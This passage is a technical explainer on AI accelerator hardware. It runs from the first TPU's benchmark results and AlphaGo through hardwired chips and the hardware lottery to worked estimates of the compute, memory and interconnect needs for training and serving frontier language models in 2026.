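The two convolutional benchmarks are AlphaGo and Inception, an image recognition network. Jouppi and colleagues do not say which is which, but CNN0 is almost certainly AlphaGo. It has 16 convolutional layers and 8 million weights, much closer to AlphaGo's published networks than CNN1's 89 layers and 100 million weights. CNN1 also has 13 pooling layers, which shrink an image as it passes through. AlphaGo does not need these because it must produce an output for every point on the board. The strongest evidence is CNN0's intensity of 2,888, which is exactly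 its batch size of 8 multiplied by the 361 points on a Go board. However, AlphaGo Lee's published networks had 12 convolutional layers rather than 16, so the benchmark may be another version.

If CNN0 is AlphaGo, the program suited the chip unusually well. It ran at 93 per cent of peak speed, 40 times as fast as on the CPU and 25 times as fast as on the GPU. Evaluating a position takes about 8 million × 361 = 2.9 billion multiply-adds, or 5.8 billion operations. At 86 trillion operations a second, the chip would evaluate 15,000 positions a second. Exchanging data with the server's CPU adds about half as much time again, reducing this to somewhat under 10,000. The CPU alone would evaluate a little over 200.

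A Go program that evaluates 200 positions a second is slow, but it still works. In the 51 seconds available per move in the Lee Sedol match, one CPU die of 2015 could have evaluated about 11,000 positions with this network, without any accelerator. In DeepMind's hardware test, each doubling beyond eight GPUs added about 56 Elo points. A 40-fold slowdown is 5.3 halvings, so at that rate it would lower the program's rating by about 300 points, reducing its chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50 to 15 per cent. The real loss could be larger, because in the same test strength fell much more steeply once the program was down to one or two GPUs.

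The difference in energy is at least as large. A server with two CPUs ran CNN0 about 80 times as fast after Google added four TPUs, while its power consumption rose by less than 20 per cent. Each evaluation therefore took roughly a sixty-seventh of the energy. This saving can decide whether a company running millions of evaluations a second can afford to offer a service, but it would barely change the electricity bill of someone playing Go at home.

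The comparison has several limits, and most of them favour the TPU:

- The CPU results use 32-bit arithmetic. Google had converted only one network to 8 bits for the CPU, and that made it about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's lead over the CPU in performance per watt would have fallen from between 41 and 83 times to between 12 and 24.
- The GPU ran without its boost mode, which would have made LSTM1 1.4 times as fast. Google kept boost off because of the extra power and cooling.
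- The response-time limits hurt the CPU and GPU most. To answer within 7 milliseconds on MLP0, they had to use batches of 16, while the TPU could use 200. With the limit lifted, the TPU's lead on that network falls from 41 to 21 times over the CPU, and from 17 to 8 times over the GPU.
- The chips date from 2015. By 2017, Nvidia had a data-centre GPU, the P40, that could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the TPU's peak, although it used far more power.
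- The networks were Google's own, and every author but one had worked on the TPU.

A factor of 40 for AlphaGo is therefore probably near the top of the range. A fairer test might have shown a factor of 10 or 15 over a well-programmed CPU, and less over a newer GPU.

### Moving a network from one chip to another

Programmers rarely write instructions for the TPU directly. They describe the network in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and software translates the description into instructions for whichever chip is available. The six benchmark networks took only 100 to 1,500 lines each. Jouppi and colleagues designed the TPU's software to accept the same programs as Google's GPUs, so that developers could move their applications to the TPU quickly.

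The first time a network runs on a TPU, the driver (the program that controls the chip) converts the network's description into TPU instructions, puts the data in the order the grid requires and writes the weights into the TPU's memory. Later runs skip these steps and go at full speed. If the weights have 32 bits each, someone must also quantise them (round them to 8 bits). None of this requires retraining the network.

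DeepMind moved AlphaGo from GPUs to TPUs more than once. The network stays the same after a move, but its outputs can differ slightly because the chips round numbers differently.

Translation guarantees that the program runs, but making it run fast can take much more work. Google's engineers found the CPU's 8-bit instructions so hard to use well that they converted only one network to use them. CNN1 could also have run faster on the TPU, but its developers already had a 70-fold improvement over the CPU and saw little reason to reorganise it.

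### From general chips to a single model in silicon

The first TPU lies towards one end of a range of designs. The more a manufacturer fixes in the hardware, the less software can change afterwards:

| Chip | What the hardware fixes | What software can still choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPU | A set of general instructions | Any program |
| GPU | Thousands of simple units working in parallel | Any program, though only highly parallel ones run fast |
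| TPU | A grid for multiplying matrices | Any network made mostly of matrix multiplications |
| Hardwired chip | One network, including its weights | Minor settings and small adjustments |

The boundary between TPUs and other processors has become less clear since 2015, because data-centre GPUs and many home computers now contain matrix units too. Google has meanwhile specialised further, splitting its TPUs in 2026 into a training chip, the TPU 8t, and an inference chip, the TPU 8i.

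The HC1, a hardwired chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released for anyone to download. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes how Taalas builds the weights into the transistors, so the chip never has to fetch them from separate memory. Fetching weights limited the speed of four of the six networks on the first TPU.

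A language model's speed is measured in tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of a word. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's co-founder, Bajic, reports that the company's chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times as fast as the best rival, with a tenth of the power. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) recorded 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second in an outside test on ordinary questions. The model uses all its weights to produce each token, and they take up at least 3 gigabytes even at 3 bits each. To generate 17,000 tokens a second one after another, a conventional chip would have to read more than 50 terabytes a second from memory, or 1,500 times what the first TPU's memory could deliver.

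These are speeds for one user at a time. A GPU can serve many users together and reuse each weight for all of them, so it compares better on total output than on single-user speed.

The HC1 gives up accuracy and flexibility in return. Bajic acknowledges that its 3-bit and 6-bit weights make answers somewhat worse than the same model would give on a GPU. Users can change how much text the model takes into account and add small sets of extra weights to adjust its behaviour. Running a different model requires a new chip, although CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change.

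Bajic says Taalas can go from receiving a new model to having a finished chip in two months, but the HC1 does not yet demonstrate that pace. When the chip launched in February, Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noted that its model dated from July 2024 and presumed that preparing a chip takes quite a long time. AMD (2026), which makes CPUs and GPUs, nonetheless agreed in August to buy Taalas. The purchase closed in November for about $2.9 billion, almost half of which depends on later conditions, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

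The HC1 is useless without Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's weights are still an ordinary file that people also run on GPUs and home computers.

### How hardware steers research

Specialised chips can also influence which AI systems people build. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

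Hooker's main example is neural networks, which lost the hardware lottery for decades before winning it. Researchers had invented the main training method by the 1960s, reinvented it twice by 1988, and used it to train convolutional networks by 1989. But CPUs were poorly suited to the matrix multiplications involved, and deep networks became widely accepted only after researchers began using GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

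Hooker argues that chips such as the TPU put other approaches at a greater disadvantage, because they make only the mainstream approach cheaper. Designing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers prefer to support operations that they know will sell. Hooker thinks this has held back the capsule network, an image recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Some of its steps do not reduce neatly to large matrix multiplications, and researchers found it difficult to train on specialised chips.

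The first TPU multiplies zeros like any other number, because its designers had no time to add circuits for skipping them. In one study that Jouppi and colleagues cite, 44 per cent of the numbers passing through a network were zeros, and a chip that skipped them ran 1.4 times as fast on average. Designing a network with even more zeros would therefore not have made it run faster on the first TPU.

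The historical part of Hooker's case is strong. The claim about today's chips is harder to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can rerun the history of an idea on different hardware. Capsule networks may have failed for reasons other than hardware. Lu is more optimistic, arguing that one kind of specialised machine can serve the whole field because deep learning consists mostly of linear algebra. Later developments give Lu's view some support. Google designed the first TPU before the current type of language model existed, yet later TPUs run such models well because the models also consist mainly of matrix multiplications.

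Both views are compatible with Turing's principle. The 16,000 CPU cores trained the cat network, and a CPU can run a capsule network today. The hardware changed how much it costs to try an idea, which can determine which ideas a researcher with a fixed budget tests.

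## Why training a frontier model takes a linked cluster

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Most today are language models, which use the same multiplications and additions as AlphaGo's networks but can have more than ten thousand times as many weights. In the main part of training, the program feeds the network text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

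One chip could do every calculation needed to train a frontier model, but it would take more than a century, and the numbers involved would not fit in its memory. Companies therefore split the work across thousands of accelerators. These have to exchange results many times a minute, so the links between them matter as much as the chips.

### How much arithmetic training takes

When the network predicts a token, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working backwards takes about 4 more, because at each layer the training program calculates both how to change the weights and how the layer's inputs contributed to the error, which it needs for correcting the layer before. This gives a simple rule:

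training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), by Nvidia engineers, applies the rule both to mixtures of experts and to models that use all their weights for every token. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is minor for short texts but can be most of the computation for very long ones.

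Take a model with 100 billion active weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 100 teraflops, would need about 3,800 years to finish the training run. Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, has a rated peak of 12.6 petaflops (12,600 teraflops) with 4-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) report in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the chip's matrix unit, so its 8-bit peak should be about 6.3 petaflops. If the chip averaged 40 per cent of that 8-bit peak throughout the run, it would still need about 150 years.

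Google links 9,600 of these chips into a unit called a superpod, with a 4-bit peak of 121 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). With the same assumptions, the superpod would take

1.2 × 10²⁵ / (121 × 10¹⁸ × ½ × 0.4) ≈ 500,000 seconds,

or about six days. The 40 per cent is the least certain number here. Mixtures of experts are harder to run efficiently than models that use all their weights, and at 20 per cent the job would take eleven or twelve days.

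The rule also gives sensible results for real models. In *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply it to Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. They calculate that 18,823 TPU v5p chips, an older type, could train the model in about 17 days at half their peak speed.

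### How much memory training takes

During training, memory has to hold several numbers for every weight. The gradient shows how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights, also keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, which smooth the adjustments and give every weight its own step size. The program also stores a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding does not erase small adjustments. A typical budget is:

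| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
| --- | --- |
| The weight, in the format used for multiplying | 2 |
| Its gradient | 2 |
| A precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three items are the optimiser state. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes of memory. A TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory mounted beside the processor, so the model would need 75 chips to hold it. The trillion weights include every expert, even those that a given token does not use.

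The total memory needed depends on the number formats. Nvidia's engineers allow 4 bytes for each gradient, bringing their total to 18 bytes per weight, or about 7.3 terabytes for the 405-billion-weight version of Llama. Austin and colleagues count only 10 bytes per weight because they leave out the gradients and the separate precise copy of the weights. At 10 to 18 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs the memory of 47 to 84 chips.

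Training also has to store activations, the outputs of each layer, because the program needs them again when it works backwards through the network. For the large Llama model, these take another 5.6 terabytes with texts of 8,000 tokens. Activations grow with the amount of text processed at once, and can take far more space than everything else in memory. Austin and colleagues calculate that a 13-billion-weight model trained on 16 million tokens at a time needs 130 gigabytes for weights and optimiser state but 42 terabytes for activations.

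Engineers can reduce the memory needed for training by discarding activations and computing them again when needed. Recomputing all of them adds about a third to the arithmetic, while recomputing only the ones that take the least computation adds less than 5 per cent. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs would need about 200 gigabytes per GPU without such measures, two and a half times what an Nvidia H100 holds. Selective recomputation saves 42 gigabytes of that, and other techniques save more.

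A trillion-weight model therefore needs perhaps a hundred chips for memory alone, and developers use more to finish training sooner. If 100 billion of those weights were active, as in the example above, 75 TPU 8t chips would take two years to train it.

### How engineers divide the job

There are four main ways to split a training job, and large runs combine them:

| Division | What each chip works on | What the chips exchange |
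| --- | --- | --- |
| By data | The whole network, for its own share of the text | Gradients for all the weights, at every step |
| Within layers | A slice of each layer's table of weights | Partial results, at every layer |
| By layers | A few consecutive layers | The outputs of its last layer, passed to the next chip |
| By experts | Some of the experts | Tokens, sent to the chips that hold their experts and back |

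A training step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of text. When engineers divide the work by data, each chip holds a copy of the network and calculates gradients for its share of the batch. The chips add up their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network this way. The chips can do much of the exchange of gradients while they are still calculating those for earlier layers.

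The simple form of division by data requires every chip to hold the whole network with its gradients and optimiser state, which is impossible at 16 terabytes. The usual solution is to store only a share of these numbers on each chip. The chips collect each layer's weights from one another just before they are needed and discard the copies after use.

To divide the two-by-two layer from the previous section, one chip could compute y₁ = 2x₁ + 1x₂ and another y₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Both chips need the full input, and the next layer needs both outputs, so the chips have to communicate before they can go on. They can't fill this wait with other work as easily, so engineers rarely split a layer more than 8 to 16 ways.

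Dividing the model by layers needs the least communication, but the later chips are idle until the earlier ones finish. Engineers reduce the idle time by cutting the batch into small pieces. While the second chip works on the first piece, the first chip starts on the second.

Dividing a model by experts keeps each expert whole, which is more efficient than slicing a sub-network that is already small. However, the router selects experts separately for each token, so the traffic is hard to predict, and chips with heavily used experts can delay the others.

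Nvidia's engineers describe an example with 256 GPUs. It splits each layer four ways, the text of each document two ways, the batch eight ways and the stack of layers four ways (4 × 2 × 8 × 4 = 256). The expert layers use the same GPUs arranged differently, with the experts spread over groups of 64.

### Why link speed limits the cluster

For division by data, a short calculation shows when the links become the bottleneck. While working backwards, a chip does about 4 operations per weight for each token in its share of the batch. It also has to move about 4 bytes per weight, since each 2-byte gradient must go into the total and the total must come back. The number of weights cancels out, and the chip stays busy only if

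tokens per chip in each step > operations per second / bytes per second over the links

The roofline model applies here too, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. A TPU v5p does 460 trillion 16-bit operations a second and exchanges 180 gigabytes a second with its neighbours along one line of chips. Each chip therefore needs at least 2,550 tokens per step to keep the links from limiting its speed, or 850 if it uses its links in all three directions.

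Austin and colleagues apply this to a 13-billion-weight model trained on 4,096 chips, with 3 million tokens per step. Each chip gets about 730 tokens, fewer than the 850 needed to avoid waiting for the links. Splitting each layer four ways as well lowers this minimum to about 235 tokens, which removes the bottleneck. A step then takes 0.3 seconds at 40 per cent of peak speed.

If the work were divided among chips only by splitting the data, about 52 gigabytes would pass through each chip's links at every training step. That transfer would take a tenth of a second on the TPU v5p and 19 hours over the 6-megabit cable modem mentioned earlier, so training over ordinary internet links requires methods that exchange much less data.

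A larger batch gives the chips more work between exchanges, but the gradient is an average over the batch, and once the batch covers enough text, adding more hardly changes that average. Very large batches can also make training unstable. If the batch cannot grow, each added chip leaves fewer tokens for the others, until the speed of the links limits the speed of training. Doubling the link speed roughly doubles the number of chips that can usefully divide a batch's data among them.

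Some links can be slower than others. A TPU v5p chip has only about 6 gigabytes a second for traffic outside its pod, which holds up to 8,960 chips. Pods can still divide the training data between them, because all the chips in a pod share the job of sending its gradients. Austin and colleagues put the minimum batch at about 71,000 tokens per pod, far below what a large run uses. Engineers therefore split the data between closely linked groups of chips, and use the methods that need constant communication only within each group.

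Mixtures of experts are harder to arrange this way because a token may need experts anywhere in the cluster. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that, unless optimised, sending tokens to and from experts can take up to 60 per cent of the training time of a model like DeepSeek-V3. The main cause is that links between servers are 5 to 10 times slower than those within a closely linked group.

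When chips work in step, a failure in one prevents the others from completing the step, and the program may have to go back to its last saved state. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google designed the TPU 8t to spend over 97 per cent of its time on useful work, partly by routing around broken links without stopping the job. That figure is a target, and Vahdat gives no measurements. At 97 per cent, a six-day run would lose about four hours.

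### The training hardware of 2026

Google announced the TPU 8t in April 2026. Nvidia's current equivalent is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack containing 72 Rubin GPUs. The specifications below come from Gupta and Mugazambi, Vahdat and Nvidia, and the last row applies the earlier assumptions to the example of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations:

| | Google TPU 8t | Nvidia Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak training speed per chip, 4-bit | 12.6 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
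| Peak training speed per chip, 8-bit | about 6.3 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| Memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 6.5 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Closely linked unit | superpod, 9,600 chips | rack, 72 chips |
| Unit's peak speed, 4-bit | 121 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
| Unit's memory | 2 petabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Example run on one unit | 6 days | 9 months |

A Rubin GPU is almost three times as fast as a TPU 8t, but Google links far more chips directly than Nvidia does. Matching the rated speed of one Google superpod takes 48 Nvidia racks. A single rack could hold the 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-weight model, with some room left for activations, but training would take nine months, and few companies would wait that long.

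The chips in a superpod form a three-dimensional grid. In the TPU v5p, which uses the same layout, each chip links directly to its six nearest neighbours, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes. The ends of each row join up, which halves the longest distance between chips. This layout suits exchanges between neighbours, which is how chips usually add up gradients. It is less suited to expert traffic, because a message may need 16 hops to cross a block of 1,024 chips.

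A separate network can join more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 superpods. It carries up to 47 petabits a second, or about 44 gigabytes a second per chip, which is roughly 150 times slower than the chip reads its own memory. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can extend a single training job to more than a million chips, with nearly proportional gains in speed. If the gains were exactly proportional and the batch were large enough to keep all the chips busy, 14 superpods would finish the example run in about ten hours.

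A GPU moves data more slowly the farther the data has to travel. According to Nvidia, a Rubin GPU reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, but exchanges data at 3 terabytes a second within its rack and 0.45 terabytes a second with other racks.

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 60 layers and 37 billion active weights, and sends each token to eight experts as a list of 7,000 two-byte numbers. In each layer, sending the token out and returning the results moves about 224 kilobytes. Only half of each link's quoted speed is available for sending, so the transfer takes 0.15 microseconds within a rack and 1 microsecond between racks. At 40 per cent of its 8-bit peak, the GPU takes about 0.18 microseconds to do the arithmetic for that token and layer. It can overlap most of the communication with arithmetic inside a rack, but between racks it would spend most of its time waiting.

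These systems are already common. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 racks a month, containing at least 72,000 GPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

Nvidia's comparison of Rubin with the previous generation assumes training a mixture of experts with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens in a month. If one weight in twenty is active, roughly the proportion in DeepSeek-V3, the training takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as the example used here. With 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, finishing in a month would take about 16,500 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia fits 40,000 into a 100-megawatt data centre, so the run would use around 40 megawatts.

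The largest data centres are more than ten times that size. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies data centres using satellite images and permits, estimated that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, could supply 1,246 megawatts to its computers. Amazon's New Carlisle site came second with 1,037 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s.

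The 1,246 megawatts is the computers' maximum supply. Average consumption at such sites is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, or about 750 to 1,000 megawatts here. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to the capacity a site needs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a margin of error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction for about 80 per cent of estimates. That margin is wider than the gap between first and second place, so their order could be wrong.

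The ranking may also change soon. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power. The difference implies that computing capacity per watt is doubling about every two years. On 6 December, Elon Musk predicted that the power capacity of Colossus 2 would double within about 30 days, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. Epoch AI had projected that the site would have only 1,531 megawatts when completed in 2027.

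A data centre can run many jobs at once, including inference for customers, and several companies use Colossus 2. A single training run may therefore use only part of a data centre's computing capacity.

A TPU 8t superpod has almost twice as many chips as the 5,000 first-generation TPUs that played AlphaZero's training games, but its peak speed at 8 bits is about 130 times as high, so most of the increase comes from faster chips. The advertised 121 exaflops would make the ratio about 260, but that figure counts 4-bit operations. Even the 8-bit comparison is inexact, because the first TPU worked with whole numbers and the TPU 8t works with numbers that have a fractional part.

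AlphaZero's chips played separate games, whereas all 9,600 chips in a superpod can work in step on one network. After the main training, language models now go through a stage more like AlphaZero's, in which they generate answers and the program adjusts their weights according to the results. The six-operation rule does not count the computation used to generate those answers, so it understates the total for a finished model.

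### What is left when training ends

The cluster produces a file of weights. Once training ends, the gradients, optimiser state and stored activations are no longer needed, unless the company wants to resume training later. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, down from 16 during training, and fits on a single hard disk.

The finished model does not need the cluster that trained it. Its weights no longer change, so thousands of chips no longer have to add up gradients. The company can use the cluster to train its next model, or split the cluster into many smaller systems that each run a copy of the finished model.

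## What running a trained frontier model requires

After training, a company has to decide how many chips to use for each copy of the model. Together, the chips must have enough memory to hold the model. Their memory bandwidth limits how fast one user gets an answer. Total output, in tokens per second across all users, determines how many people the company can serve or how large a search it can run. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim such as "this model needs 32 chips" means little unless it also gives the speed and the number of users.

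### Memory for the weights and the cache

A language model handles a request in two stages. It processes the whole prompt at once (the user's question, plus any documents and earlier conversation), then generates the answer one token at a time, running the network once per token. In its attention layers, the network compares the current token with the earlier ones. Recalculating the earlier tokens' numbers every time would waste a great deal of work, so the software keeps them in a store called the cache. Memory has to hold both the weights and this cache:

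memory in bytes = weights × bits per weight / 8 + cache

cache in bytes = tokens × layers × numbers stored per token in each layer × bytes per number

A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, not counting any cache. Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so two can hold the model. Training it would take 16 terabytes of memory, which would require 75 of Google's TPU 8t training chips.

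The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model of this size, a mixture of experts from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. The model card for a later version, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, specifies 4-bit weights and texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Kimi K2 compresses its cache to 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 70 kilobytes per token, or 18 gigabytes for a text of the maximum length. Two TPU 8i chips have 76 gigabytes left after loading the 500 gigabytes of weights, enough for the caches of four such texts.

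Two chips leave little spare memory, though. Many 4-bit formats also store a scale for each small block of weights. In MXFP4, a common one, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the file to 531 gigabytes. Developers often keep the attention layers at 16 bits, which makes the file larger still, and a file over 576 gigabytes would need a third chip.

The cache matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a code editor and reading the results. Nvidia (2026) plotted text length in 230 recorded agent sessions. The median grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, although few sessions lasted that long. Kimi K2's cache would grow from 2 to 14 gigabytes over such a session, and each user needs a separate cache.

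When the caches outgrow the HBM, operators move some of them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Otherwise the chips have to process the same text again. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at a time on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. With only HBM for the caches, 60 per cent of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. Adding shared solid-state storage raised output per GPU-hour 3.7 times. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the test probably shows it at its best, but both set-ups used the same GPUs.

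### Speed for one user

To generate a token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory, and they cannot start on the next token until they have finished this one. This puts a ceiling on the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

In the trillion-weight example, 32 billion active weights at 4 bits come to 16 gigabytes per token. A TPU 8i reads 8,601 gigabytes a second. If the weights for each token are spread evenly over the two chips, the ceiling is

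2 × 8,601 / 16 ≈ 1,075 tokens a second.

A model that used all its weights for every token would have to read 500 gigabytes each time and could produce at most 34 tokens a second. The cache grows with the text, which lowers the maximum speed. At the longest text length, the chips read 18 gigabytes of cache for each token on top of the 16 gigabytes of weights, which roughly halves the maximum speed to 500 tokens a second.

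At these speeds the arithmetic units are almost entirely idle. The two chips perform 64 billion operations per token, two for each active weight, so 1,075 tokens a second takes about 69 teraflops. Their combined peak is 20,200 teraflops with 4-bit numbers, so a single user takes up about a third of 1 per cent of their capacity. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of study notes, shows the same for a much smaller model. An Nvidia H100 running a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights can generate at most 238 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are almost entirely idle.

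Processing the prompt is faster than generating text because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for many tokens. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* describes prompt processing as limited by arithmetic speed and generation as limited by memory bandwidth. At 40 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed, the two TPU 8i chips could process a prompt of 100,000 tokens in about 0.8 seconds, not counting the work of comparing the tokens with one another. Generating 100,000 tokens would take them at least a minute and a half.

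Engineers can partly get round the ceiling by using a small predictor to guess the next few tokens. The full model then checks all the guesses in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt, and keeps those that match its own output. If three guesses are right, one pass has produced at least three tokens. This helps less with a mixture of experts, because different tokens need different experts and the chips have to read all the experts those tokens need.

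### A large open-weight model of late 2026

In November 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion of them active, and accepts texts of around a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

The size of the file depends on the number format, and here the model cards differ. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has the label "8-bit precision". The card for *Kimi K3*, the model it builds on, specifies 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. K3.1 Pro probably keeps that format, in which case the label may refer to the activations or to how the file packs its numbers. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the model at about 5.6 terabytes with 16-bit weights and 1.4 terabytes with 4-bit weights. The two formulas give these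 requirements:

| | Trillion-weight example, 4-bit | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4-bit | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in memory | 500 GB | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB |
| Fewest TPU 8i chips | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Read per token, without cache | 16 GB | 52 GB | 104 GB |
| Ceiling for one user, tokens/s | 1,075 | 827 | 827 |

The 8-bit version has twice as many bytes to read but is no slower than the 4-bit version, because it runs on twice as many chips. The 4-bit version takes up about 1.5 terabytes once the block scales are counted, so it needs a sixth chip.

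The cache is small for a model that accepts a million tokens. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention that condenses all the earlier text into a block of fixed size, so only the other 24 add to the cache as the text grows. If each of those 24 stores as much per token as a layer of Kimi K2, a million tokens would take about 29 gigabytes. According to 问舟, for K3.1 Pro Moonshot AI replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones, which use only part of the earlier text.

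Kimi K3 does not require Google's chips. Its published speed tests used Nvidia hardware, and Huawei has announced software for running it on Huawei accelerators.

### Why many users make the chips efficient

Inference software groups users' requests into a batch and generates one token for each request at every step, because a chip can read each weight once and use it for many users. Batching gets the most output from a chip, as Tom's Hardware explains in its account of an inference benchmark.

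With a mixture of experts, small batches save less, because each user's token may go to different experts. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of its expert layers and sends every token to 16 of them. If tokens chose experts at random, a batch of B tokens would use this share of them:

1 − (1 − 16/896)^B

Almost all of Kimi K3's weights belong to experts, so the formula also gives a good estimate of how much the chips have to read at each step:

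| Users in the batch | Share of experts in use | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 52 GB | 52 GB |
| 8 | 13% | 210 GB | 26 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 960 GB | 15 GB |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,400 GB | 1.4 GB |

Serving eight users together halves the reading per token compared with serving one, and serving 1,024 together cuts it to about a 38th. A real model does not route tokens to experts at random, and users with similar requests would share more experts.

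Even 1,024 users are too few to keep the arithmetic units busy. By the roofline model, a TPU 8i reaches its peak speed only if it does about 1,170 operations for each byte it reads. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight takes two operations per token, so each weight has to be used for about 290 tokens every time it is read. An expert in Kimi K3 receives only one token in 56, so the batch would need about 16,000 tokens, or about 8,000 if 8-bit activations halve the arithmetic speed. With 100,000 tokens of text per user, the caches for 16,000 users would fill the memory of more than 150 chips. Companies therefore often spread one copy of a large model over far more chips than the weights need.

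In MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, Nvidia ran Kimi K3 on 32 of its Rubin GPUs with 1,024 simultaneous queries. The system generated 41,414 tokens a second in total, and the average user received about 50 a second. It drew 101 kilowatts, or about 2.4 joules per token. On the previous generation of chips, 48 GPUs could handle only 48 simultaneous queries at a similar speed per user, and each token took 27 joules. These are Nvidia's own results, and MLCommons had not yet verified those for Rubin when Nvidia published them.

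The user pays for this efficiency in waiting time. Nexithon Technologies compares two MLCommons results for the same type of Rubin system:

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output, tokens/s | 804 | 48,929 |
| Output per user, tokens/s | 161 | 32 |
| Time to first token (90% of requests are faster) | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

The busy system generates 61 times as much text, but each user gets it at a fifth of the speed. Few people would put up with a chatbot that takes nine seconds to begin its answer, so Nexithon Technologies recommends counting only the requests that finish within a set time, a measure called goodput.

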